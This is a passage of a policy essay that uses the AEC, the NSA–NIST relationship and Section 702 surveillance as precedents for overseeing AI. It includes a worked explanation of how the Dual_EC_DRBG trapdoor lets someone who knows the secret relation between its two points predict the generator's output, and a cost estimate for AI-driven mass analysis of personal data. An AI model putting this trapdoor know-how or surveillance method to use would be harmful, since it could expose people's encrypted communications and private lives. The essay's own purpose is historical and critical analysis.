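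Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the advisers' doubts at a hearing the next day. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, asked for the report. The AEC offered it only if the committee would keep it confidential, and refused to give it to Michigan's governor at all. In August the AEC approved construction by three votes to one, but required the company to resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. One commissioner in the majority admitted that the AEC wouldn't ordinarily issue a permit on so little assurance, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The reactor opened, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, but there was no dangerous release of radiation.

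The AEC wanted reactors more than much of the industry did, so industry capture alone doesn't explain its behavior. Many utilities hesitated to build reactors because of the cost and the risk of accidents, and the AEC had to coax them with free research and waived fuel charges. The Joint Committee, which oversaw the AEC, was also impatient for reactors, and its pressure made the AEC keener to show results.

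Even so, the committee acted as a check. The 1954 Act required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed", so its members could object that the agency had broken a legal duty. The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, then secured a law that made the safety advisers a permanent body, required publication of their reports on reactor licences and guaranteed public hearings. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an accident-insurance bill it badly wanted. Congress could impose similar duties on an AI overseer whichever department it belonged to, although classified test results would have to be sent separately to cleared members.

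Anderson also had his staff study whether to separate promotion from regulation. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. An AI overseer with no stake in using the technology would face the same difficulty today.

### The 1974 split

In 1971 a federal appeals court joined the AEC's critics, ruling that the agency's procedures made a mockery of a new environmental law. In 1972 the AEC began hearings on reactor safety that continued, on and off, until July 1973. An official history republished by ICAAD, a human-rights group, describes the hearings as a sign that the agency was nearing its end.

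President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license civilian reactors, and an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Safety was one motive. Another, according to a Senate report in the Ford Library, was to bring together the government's scattered energy research. The research agency took over weapons production, so the act did not create an independent regulator for nuclear weapons.

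The NRC (2014) credits the separation with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but it was assessing the change that created it. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down earlier for inspection, but its inspector general concluded that it had let the plant keep running largely to spare the owner the expense.

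Others complain that the NRC became too cautious because it was not responsible for getting reactors built. It authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand explain much of that gap. The NRC's independence from the president is also limited. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he fired one of its commissioners.

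Separation ended the regulator's legal duty to promote the industry and gave Congress one agency to blame for lax regulation, but it didn't prevent industry or political capture. By the time of Davis-Besse, the NRC had been separate for 27 years and still gave weight to the owner's costs. The findings in that case suggest that an internal watchdog with access to records may matter as much as the division between agencies.

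### How far the comparison with AI goes

Companies are building AI, whereas the government built the atomic bomb. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine because it has many uses and commercial firms drive much of the research. He expects such advances to spread quickly, which makes it harder for any government to keep them to itself. Purely military applications might spread more slowly.

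Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this difference would be temporary. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicted that the US government would be running some form of project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave such a powerful technology to start-ups. If he is right, the AEC will become a much closer precedent. In autumn 2026 companies were still building the leading models, and the government depended on them for access. The AEC had no such problem with the bomb, because it owned the material and employed or paid the people who worked on it.

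Custody is also harder to establish for software. Weapons can be counted, so the AEC knew that the military had nine complete ones on Guam. An agency can copy a model, so a civilian office that held the official copy could not be sure that it was the only one.

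## The NSA and civilian computer security, 1984 to 2014

In 1987 Congress gave the lead on computer security to a civilian agency, the Commerce Department's National Bureau of Standards, but the government's best codemakers stayed at the NSA. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had received the wartime laboratories along with its legal powers. The Bureau of Standards soon became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now houses CAISI. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing an algorithm that the NSA had supplied and could probably break.

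### Reagan's directive

On 17 September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). His stated concerns were that foreign spies could break into the government's increasingly connected computers and that unclassified information could reveal secrets when combined. The text of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government computers and communications. He could "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" in that field. The Bureau of Standards could still issue computer-security standards for civilian agencies, but only if a steering group under the president's national security adviser approved them.

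The directive also limited the NSA. The agency's director could not examine another department's facilities without permission from the head of that department, and most members of the steering group were civilian cabinet secretaries. But the committee that wrote the detailed policies had 12 voting members from defence and intelligence bodies and 10 from civilian ones, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill that Congress wrote in response to the directive. An assistant defence secretary chaired the policy committee, and the NSA provided its permanent staff.

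There was a good case for putting someone in charge of civilian computer security. In 1985 Congress's auditor, the GAO, surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable to abuse. Only five had even a basic mix of physical, technical and administrative protections. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step. The NSA also had relevant experience. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption devices to the military and to private buyers, told Congress that the NSA was more methodical about communications security than the National Bureau of Standards, whose approach he considered laissez-faire.

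The NSA had its own interest in the outcome. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that campaigned against the NSA's role, quotes an internal memo in which an assistant to the NSA's director wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive. Representative Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, complained that the White House had avoided public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive. A former Treasury official who had worked on it replied that the drafters had invited every agency to their meetings. The inspector general of the health department, who led the government's study of computer crime, said he had never seen the directive.

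*The National Guards* (Goldberg, 1987), an article in the magazine *Omni*, reported that in 1985 the NSA used its new authority to study software that had counted more than a third of the votes in the 1984 elections. Glickman said that counting votes had nothing to do with national security, which few people would say today. A foreign power could well want to tamper with an election, and the NSA was better placed than a county clerk to find weaknesses in the software. But the study also gave detailed knowledge of the software to an agency whose work includes breaking into computers, and voters had no say in that.

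### What counted as "sensitive"

NSDD-145 applied to classified systems and to "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. On 29 October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, approved a much wider definition. *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (Poindexter, 1986) added information whose disclosure or loss could harm "other Federal Government interests", including those related to economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and law-enforcement information and people's private details. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of the Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition covered any data that anyone would spend money on.

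This policy applied to executive agencies and their contractors, and it let each agency head decide which information was sensitive. The NSA's director would help assess threats when an agency asked him. EPIC describes the policy as extending the NSA's authority to computers outside government, which goes further than the text does.

However, officials gave companies reason to expect more. The White House never announced the policy, and the public first heard of it on 11 November, when a Pentagon official, Diane Fountaine, spoke to a convention of database companies. She told them that the government would protect information and that the question was where it would apply the controls, according to Physics Today's *Making waves* (1987). Another Pentagon official said that the policy affected only the department's own databases. The companies had no public rule that would show which official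 was right.

Mead Data Central, which ran the Lexis and Nexis databases, said that a team from the Air Force, the CIA and the FBI had visited to ask for its subscribers' names and what it would do if the government imposed restrictions. According to Goldberg, Mead then deleted all the unclassified technical data that the government had supplied. The episode shows how the security agencies could limit access to public information without an order that anyone could challenge in court. It isn't evidence that the NSA itself spied on database users, because Mead didn't name the NSA among the visitors.

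FBI agents also asked librarians, notably in New York, to watch for foreign readers who might be collecting technical information for the Soviet Union. The FBI had begun this effort in the 1970s, before NSDD-145, and it caused an outcry when newspapers reported it in 1987. At a hearing of the national library commission that May, librarians generally wanted the government to classify any information that needed protection. Defence officials preferred librarians to use their own judgement about what to give foreigners, according to an introduction to the hearing reproduced by Free Government Information. The librarians' approach offered more accountability, because an official who classifies a document has to follow rules and take responsibility for the decision.

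Supporters of the controls feared that a foreign agent could search thousands of harmless records by computer and assemble a "mosaic" that revealed a secret. The Pentagon claimed in 1984 that public databases saved Soviet military industries years of research, but it offered no evidence, as Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) pointed out. Even if the claim was right, the controls would also have denied American scientists access to some of the same records, which were useful to them too.

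### The Computer Security Act

In January 1987 Glickman and Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, introduced a bill to move lead responsibility for securing unclassified computer systems from the NSA to the Bureau of Standards. Brooks said the NSA tended to classify everything. The American Civil Liberties Union supported the bill because the NSA had no public charter, so citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions.

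Banks had a more practical complaint about the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the Bureau had published in the 1970s and that banks used to protect electronic payments. The NSA had announced that it would stop certifying DES after 1988. A manager at BankAmerica told Congress that this decision had slowed work on the security of electronic transfers. The NSA may have had sound reasons to retire an ageing cipher, but it had made the decision for the whole banking industry without being accountable to that industry.

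The NSA's director, Lieutenant General William Odom, argued that the bill would create two programmes where one was enough. Kammer disagreed and said the two agencies had worked well together. He also told the committee that the NSA had technical skills the Bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. The GAO believed the bill could deal with this by letting the Bureau use the NSA's expertise but still make the final decision itself.

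The White House backed down and withdrew the Poindexter policy in March 1987, and the timing was partly luck. Poindexter had already lost his job over the Iran-contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the money to Nicaraguan rebels. His successors were trying to repair relations with Congress and didn't want another fight about secrecy. But NSDD-145 remained in force, and the NSA still had the lead when Agres's *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* reported on the dispute later that year.

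Congress therefore needed a statute. Reagan signed the Computer Security Act on 8 January 1988, and his *Statement on Signing the Computer Security Act of 1987* (Reagan, 1988) called it a significant step forward. The Act made the Bureau responsible for standards to protect sensitive, unclassified information in federal computers, drawing on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate". The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology explained that the Bureau would treat the NSA's guidelines as advisory and could depart from them when civilian agencies had different needs. Classified systems and those used for intelligence or weapons stayed outside the Bureau's control.

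The Act kept the president's authority over the standards but made him use it openly. The commerce secretary would issue the standards, and the president could reject or change them. He couldn't delegate that decision, and he then had to notify two congressional committees and publish a notice. These requirements are a better safeguard than an agency's civilian status alone, because Congress learns when the White House has overruled the experts.

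The GAO had worried that the original bill did too little to stop agencies from labelling ordinary data as sensitive. It also asked for a clause to protect freedom-of-information requests, and the committee added one. The database companies were satisfied, and Kenneth Allen of their trade association called the law "a tremendous step forward" (Agres, 1988, *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*). In July 1990 a new White House directive replaced NSDD-145 and limited the NSA director's role as National Manager to national-security systems.

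### The 1989 agreement

By then the civilian agency had agreed to share some of its new authority. In March 1989 Kammer, now NIST's acting director, signed a memorandum of understanding with the NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman. Kammer said the memorandum gave the agencies a way to discuss conflicts between national security and civilian needs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

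The memorandum set up a working group with three members from each agency. The group would review techniques for protecting sensitive information before the public saw them, to make sure they were consistent with national security. If the agencies couldn't settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could then go to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act on the issue in the meantime. It also agreed to ask for the NSA's help on all matters concerning cryptographic algorithms, and to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without retesting them.

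In May 1989, Milton Socolar of the GAO told Congress that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA more than the advisory role in the Act. He objected in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (Socolar 1989) that the NSA could now take a dispute to the president before the commerce secretary had issued a standard. The standard might then change or disappear without the notice to Congress that the Act required. NIST replied that the review covered only new research projects and gave the working group no power over standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay research that NIST thought worthwhile.

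Socolar was right that the wording mattered, but he acknowledged that the memorandum did not legally bind the commerce secretary. A determined secretary could have ignored the NSA's objections. But NIST would still have needed staff who could judge whether those objections were technically sound.

The next dispute was over the Digital Signature Standard, which NIST proposed in 1991. A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The campaign group CPSR used documents it had obtained under freedom-of-information law to claim that the NSA had driven the choice of algorithm and that NIST had tried to hide this. In answers published by the PRIVACY Forum, the NSA said that it thought the standard was the best choice for government, that it knew of no weaknesses in it, and that the armed forces were using it in a pilot project of their own. No back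 door in the algorithm has come to light since, so the complaint about secrecy was stronger than the one about the algorithm itself.

### An algorithm with two points

A 2002 law that replaced the Computer Security Act kept NIST in charge and required it to consult the NSA. Four years later NIST published a standard for random-number generators. Computers need random numbers to create the secret keys that protect messages, and a generator stretches a small secret into a long stream of such numbers. Someone who can predict the stream can work out the keys without breaking the cipher.

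The NSA had supplied one of the standard's four generators, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was far slower than the others. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, with all the arithmetic done on remainders after division by a large prime number. A rule defines how to add two points on the curve to get a third, and sP means the sum of s copies of the point P. A computer can calculate sP from s quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from sP on a curve of the size the standard used.

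The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. The standard also published two fixed points, P and Q. If x(A) means the first coordinate of the point A, the generator repeats two steps:

1. It replaces the state with a new one, s = x(sP).
2. It calculates x(sQ) from the new state, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the rest.

An outsider who sees an output should not be able to work backwards to s. But P and Q lie on the same curve, so some number d satisfies P = dQ. Calculating d from P and Q is infeasible, but whoever creates the points can know it by choosing a secret number and calculating one point from the other.

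Suppose an attacker knows d and has recovered the whole point R = sQ behind one output. Multiplying it by d gives

dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The attacker can use it, without knowing the old state s, to calculate every later output until the generator takes in fresh randomness.

The trick works on a curve small enough to check by hand. One such curve is y² = x³ + 2x + 2, using remainders after division by 17. If Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, then P = (10, 6). When the state is 2, the generator outputs x(2Q) = 6, and its next state is x(2P) = 16. An attacker who sees the 6 finds that (6, 3) is on the curve and multiplies it by 3 to get (16, 13), whose x-coordinate, 16, is the next state. The attacker can then predict the next output, x(16Q) = 10.

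This small example leaves out the 16 missing bits. In the standard's smallest version, the first coordinate has 256 bits and the generator outputs 240 of them. The attacker has to try all 65,536 (2^16) possible values of the other 16, which an ordinary computer can do. About half of these candidates match no point on the curve. Each of the others matches two mirror-image points, but both lead to the same next state, so the attacker needs to try only one. For each remaining candidate, the attacker multiplies the point by d, predicts the next output and compares it with the real one. A wrong candidate has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the next 16 bits, so a few more bytes of output are almost certain to identify the right one.

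If the generator had dropped half of the 256 bits, the attacker would have faced 2^128 candidates, far too many to try. The designers could also have generated Q from a public phrase by a method that left nobody knowing d. In a 2004 email that NIST later released, a contractor on the project told a NIST cryptographer that the NSA had rejected this idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

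### From warning to withdrawal

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and that they didn't know whether the designer had been aware of the problem. Other cryptographers had already shown that the output was slightly less random than it should have been. NIST kept the algorithm anyway. The standard described a way for users to generate their own points, but a product had to use the published points to receive federal certification.

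In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, to make commercial encryption easier for the NSA to exploit, partly by influencing standards. The *Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers had found. NIST said it would never deliberately weaken a standard, advised people to stop using the algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, and reopened the standard for public comment. In April 2014 it removed the algorithm from its draft revision of the standard.

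Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default random number generator in one of RSA's products. RSA denied that it had ever agreed to weaken its products. If the report was accurate, the NSA used its role as a customer to spread an algorithm that it was also promoting as a standard.

Nobody has published d or proved that the NSA ever had it. In a 2015 letter to an American mathematics journal, the NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting the algorithm as soon as researchers discovered that a trapdoor was possible, and he called its failure to do so regrettable. He did not admit that the NSA had built a trapdoor or used one. The NSA may have chosen the points innocently and then defended them out of stubbornness, but it is hard to explain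 why such skilled codemakers would overlook so simple a relation between two points, or refuse the easy way to remove suspicion.

Knowing d would also not have let an attacker break every system. The attacker needs to see enough of the generator's raw output, and most software used other generators by default. In 2014 a team led by Stephen Checkoway replaced the points with ones for which it knew d, then attacked several products that used the algorithm to protect web connections. The attack on one took seconds, while others required much more computing because they revealed less of the output.

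An agency that plants a back door may not be the only one to use it. In 2015 the network-equipment company Juniper announced that someone had secretly changed the code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced it with a different one. Whoever knew the matching secret number could then read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private.

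### What NIST's reviewers found

NIST asked a panel of outside experts to examine how this had happened. The panel included Ron Rivest, who co-invented a widely used encryption method, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet. It reported in July 2014 that NIST needed more cryptographers of its own. The panel wrote that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary.

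One panel member's individual report recorded NIST's explanation of the failure. People had raised the problem several times while NIST was developing the standard, but the team had trusted the NSA's expertise too much, relied on a small circle that was slow to accept outside criticism, and kept poor records. Although the law gave NIST the final decision, its staff let the NSA's judgement replace their own, so the NSA did not need to give an order.

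The 1987 Act therefore took the lead on civilian computer security away from the NSA but didn't make NIST independent of it. NIST gained a legal right to disagree with the NSA, but this was of little use because it lacked the expertise to tell when it should. The AEC, by contrast, had the experts but also had a duty to promote the technology they were judging.

NIST still had reason to accept the NSA's help. In the 1970s many people suspected that the NSA had used its secret advice on DES to weaken the cipher. Around 1990 academic researchers published a powerful new way of attacking ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. One of the IBM designers later confirmed that his team and the NSA had known about the method when they worked on DES. The NSA's advice had made DES stronger against that attack, but the agency had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key. By 1998 the Electronic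 Frontier Foundation could try enough keys to break DES in less than three days.

For years outsiders could not tell the NSA's good advice on DES from the bad, and NIST was little better able to judge the agency's advice on Dual_EC_DRBG. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the algorithm and its two points. An NSA standard for classified systems might never have received that scrutiny. But publication only enabled outsiders to warn NIST, which did not act on the warning until six years later, after an illegal leak.

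### The proposal to split the NSA

The deeper conflict was between the NSA's defensive and offensive missions, which often involved the same software. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama after the Snowden disclosures proposed separating the two missions by moving the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, into a new agency within the Defense Department. The group, whose five members included a former acting director of the CIA and a former White House counterterrorism chief, also urged the government not to undermine encryption standards.

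In the NSA's favor, the group said it knew of no case in which the US government had created a vulnerability in widely available commercial software that let criminals or foreign governments decrypt people's data. The group had access to classified information, so this is some evidence against the worst suspicions. But the statement does not rule out a back door that only the NSA could open.

A separate defensive agency would have had a clearer reason to report weaknesses instead of saving them for later use. The same choice now arises with software flaws that AI models find. The agency could also have given NIST expert advice without having a stake in breaking the standards it reviewed. But people learn to defend systems partly by attacking them, and a new agency might have lost touch with the best codebreakers. It would also still have answered to the defence secretary and the president.

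Obama did not adopt the proposal. In February 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, announced a reorganisation that instead merged the defensive directorate with the one that gathered foreign signals. He argued that the two groups would do better work together. In 2019 the NSA created a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave defence its own leadership again but kept it inside the agency.

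## Surveillance law and what AI makes affordable

American surveillance law mostly limits what the government may collect. It does much less to limit what officials do with information they already hold, partly because no agency could hire enough people to read it all. The NSA hopes AI will ease that shortage, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. If it does, the shortage will no longer protect people's privacy, and they will have to rely on the law.

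### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without a separate court order for each person. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) explains the process. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court a certification describing the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments. They also submit rules for choosing targets, protecting information about Americans and searching the results.

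If the court approves, the NSA and the FBI can choose targets themselves for up to a year. An analyst picks an email address or phone number and records why its user is probably a foreigner abroad with useful intelligence. The American company that carries the messages must then hand them over.

The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. They are not allowed to target Americans, but they can collect an American's messages to a target. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans this affects. But it has good reason to value the programme. Almost two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief contained Section 702 information in 2025, according to Reason.

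### Searching for an American

Once the messages are in a database, an agent can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address. The agencies call this a "U.S. person query", and it doesn't require a warrant. The agent must have specific grounds to expect foreign intelligence from the search. A 2024 law also requires FBI agents to have a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit each of these FBI queries within 180 days. It also ended most FBI searches that looked only for evidence of a crime.

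The FBI's numbers have fallen enormously:

| Year (December to November) | FBI queries about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The government first reported up to 3.4 million queries for 2021, including duplicates. The lower figure in the table comes from The Record. The government attributed about 1.9 million of the 2021 queries to an investigation of foreign hackers, in which the FBI searched for possible victims, so that year was unusual. The 2025 number is about a third higher than the 2024 number, although ODNI calls the increase slight.

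These numbers count search terms, not people, and one American may have several phone numbers and email addresses. They can also overstate the searches for Americans, because the FBI counts every term in a batch of 50 even if only one relates to an American. The FBI searches only a small part of the collection. In 2025 it received the communications of about 3% of the targets, or roughly 10,600. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used or approved another 7,724 terms to search the content of messages.

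FBI staff ran more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, before the numbers fell, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, people at the January 6 attack on the Capitol, journalists and members of Congress. The surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread". Civil-liberties groups also point to searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

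The best-documented abuse of Section 702 was by the FBI, an intelligence agency that also investigates crimes and belongs to a civilian department, the Justice Department. The FBI can open a criminal case against the people it looks up, while the NSA collects far more data but cannot arrest anyone. The FBI's abuse is evidence for the reply that civilian control doesn't prevent misuse, though the FBI could only misuse the data because the intelligence programme had collected it.

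### Data that agencies buy

Agencies can also avoid the Section 702 procedures altogether by buying personal data about Americans from brokers instead of obtaining it by warrant. Phone apps, cars and websites collect much of this data, known as commercially available information, including records of where people go.

In June 2023 the office of Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, released a declassified report by a panel of outside advisers she had appointed. The panel concluded that commercial data now covered nearly everyone, and that agencies could once have gathered such data only by targeting individuals for a stated reason, if at all. It found the data valuable for intelligence but warned that officials could misuse it to pry into private lives or damage reputations. The agencies had no full list of the data they were buying, so the panel recommended that they make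 one.

The NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, confirmed in a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that the agency was buying "netflow" records. These show which computers connected to each other and when, but not what they sent. Some covered connections entirely inside the United States. Netflow helps the NSA trace hackers, but it can also reveal that someone visited the website of a suicide hotline or an abortion clinic. Nakasone wrote that the NSA did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

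The main Supreme Court decision on location data is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that long-term location records reveal a person's family, political, religious and sexual associations. He called the decision narrow and wrote that it did not consider collection for foreign affairs or national security.

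The carriers in *Carpenter* had to hand over the records, while brokers sell such records willingly. The Pentagon's intelligence chief told Wyden that he knew of no law requiring a court order for data that foreign governments and private companies could also buy. Wyden answers that people never knowingly agreed to the sale, and that a warrant rule achieves little if an agency can buy the same records. *Chatrie v. United States*, a later location case that the Supreme Court agreed to hear, also concerned data that police had demanded from a company, Google, rather than bought.

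In 2024, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines issued a framework that asked intelligence agencies to apply extra safeguards to sensitive commercial data. But it was an executive policy, so a later director could change it without asking Congress.

### Analysing data the government already holds

The law generally doesn't treat the analysis of lawfully acquired data as a new search. ODNI makes this argument about Section 702, saying that a query is a basic step in reviewing information the government already has and collects nothing more. The surveillance court has repeatedly approved the query procedures as constitutional. Purchased data gets no equivalent court review. Intelligence agencies have rules, approved by the attorney general, on what they may keep and share about Americans, but the executive branch wrote those rules and can revise them.

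One federal court has ruled differently. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, an appeals court held in 2019 that searching stored Section 702 data could need a constitutional justification separate from the one for collecting it. A trial judge then ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching the data without a warrant for information about Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident who had pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism. Her opinion, unsealed in January 2025, still refused to suppress the evidence. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that the distinction between collecting and searching is less secure than the agencies suggest.

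AI could make that distinction matter much more, because the query rules depend on someone using a search term to find an American. An analyst could ask a model to read everything a foreign target received last month and summarise who wrote and why. The summary might describe a dozen Americans even though nobody had searched for any of their names. Since the analyst is already allowed to read the target's mail, this is arguably the same work done faster. It is less clear whether asking the model for more about one of those Americans would count as a query.

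Agencies have already disagreed with the surveillance court over search filters, a much simpler tool than AI. According to Reason, an FBI drop-down menu let agents narrow search results to particular people in a conversation, some of whom might be Americans. The FBI didn't originally treat this as a separate query, but the Justice Department later concluded that it was one. In March 2026 the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records the law requires, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. An AI model that answers questions in plain English could do the same filtering many times in one conversation.

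Purchased data has even fewer limits of this kind. Without intercepting anyone's messages, a government can combine location data, netflow and public posts into the kind of "mosaic" about its own citizens that the Pentagon once feared from foreign agents. Most of the records would be dull on their own, and until recently combining them for a million people would have taken an impossible number of analysts.

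### An illustrative cost

Suppose an agency wanted a model to read 20,000 tokens a day about each of a million people. A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, so this is roughly 15,000 words per person, or an hour's reading. These numbers don't describe any known programme.

The model would process 20,000 tokens for each of a million people, or 20 billion tokens a day. At $2 per million input tokens, a list price in September 2026, this would cost about $40,000 a day, or four cents a person. Human readers would need a million hours, which would take 125,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. At $50 an hour each, they would cost $50 million a day, or 1,250 times as much.

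The same calculation applies to data the government already has. Using a model to read 20,000 tokens a day for each of the 349,823 Section 702 targets would cost about $14,000 a day. That would be lawful, since the targets are foreigners, but the model would also process whatever Americans had written to them.

The $40,000 figure leaves out most of what a real programme would cost. An agency would first have to collect or buy the text, and few people produce 15,000 words a day. The agency would also need secure computers for classified data and would have to pay for the model's written answers, since AI companies usually charge more for output than for input.

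The calculation also leaves out errors. Suppose 100 of the million people are real threats, and the model finds 99 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. About 1,000 innocent people would be flagged, roughly nine in ten of all those flagged. If an analyst spent two hours checking each flag, the agency would need about 275 analysts, which is a serious expense but a small fraction of the 125,000 analysts needed otherwise.

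An agency looking for terrorists has to do this follow-up because false leads waste its time, but an official who wants to intimidate critics could skip it, since a mistaken audit or a visit from an agent might frighten people just as well. The savings from AI would therefore be largest when officials skip the follow-up.

The calculation uses a public price, so moving oversight to the Commerce Department would not make mass analysis more expensive. It would only make it harder for a security agency to use an unrestricted test copy to get around a seller's terms, such as Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance.

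### The case for trusting the intelligence agencies

The agencies that use Section 702 work under more outside supervision than most of government. A civilian agency that buys location data usually has no special court to approve its search rules, and Homeland Security's use of pooled data for immigration enforcement raises separate problems. The surveillance court and the intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies, whose lawyers also review individual searches. NSA lawyers must approve each search term associated with an American before an analyst can use it to search the content of messages, and the Justice Department later reviews every approval. ODNI says the agencies must report every violation they identify to the court and Congress, even when it affects only foreigners.

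The court does sometimes refuse government applications. In February 2025 it rejected one to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules didn't spell out the stricter legal standard for using information about Americans. The government changed the rules, and the court approved them in April. Few civilian agencies have to persuade a judge before they begin analysing data.

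The controls also appear to have changed behaviour. In April 2026 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the FBI had followed the new query rules 98.5% of the time, and that agencies had followed the targeting rules more than 99% of the time. The staff inferred that the reforms were deterring unnecessary searches, and worried that FBI agents had become reluctant to make proper searches, according to Reason.

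These percentages are less reassuring than they look because nobody can audit a search that the software never logged. At 98.5% compliance, about 111 of the 7,413 queries in 2025 would have broken the rules. If agents had also run 1,000 unlogged and improper searches through a filter, the true compliance rate would have been about 87%. The 1,000 is an illustration, since the number of unlogged searches is not public. But Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center testified to Congress in January that the FBI's failure to track all its searches meant the real total might be much higher (Goitein, 2026).

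Eight days after the March ruling on filters, the government published a fact sheet claiming 98.9% compliance. According to IBTimes UK, none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's findings. The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but let collection continue for another year. The Justice Department appealed.

Officials had until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary, and they missed the deadline. In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote to the attorney general and DNI Clayton, accusing the administration of hiding "serious abuses" while it asked Congress to renew the law.

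Here the surveillance court found the problem and the press made it public. The court's power over the filters came from Section 702 and would have been the same whichever department tested AI models. A civilian lead overseer would not have prevented the violations and probably would not have known about them.

### The watchdogs after 2025

Several of the institutions that supervise surveillance are weaker than they were when Congress wrote the 2024 rules. In January 2025 President Trump removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, leaving one member on a board that needs three to make official decisions. Two of the removed members sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge ruled that their removal was illegal and ordered their return. An appeals court suspended the order that July, which kept them off the board while the appeal continued.

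The board's staff still published their April 2026 report, whose conclusions suited the administration, but they can't show that they would have been as free to publish a damaging one. The board's value depends partly on having members of both parties who can disagree in public, and it no longer had such members.

Trump also fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, agreed that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could then send the notice and fire them again. The requirement therefore gives inspectors general little protection from a president who is willing to give notice and reasons.

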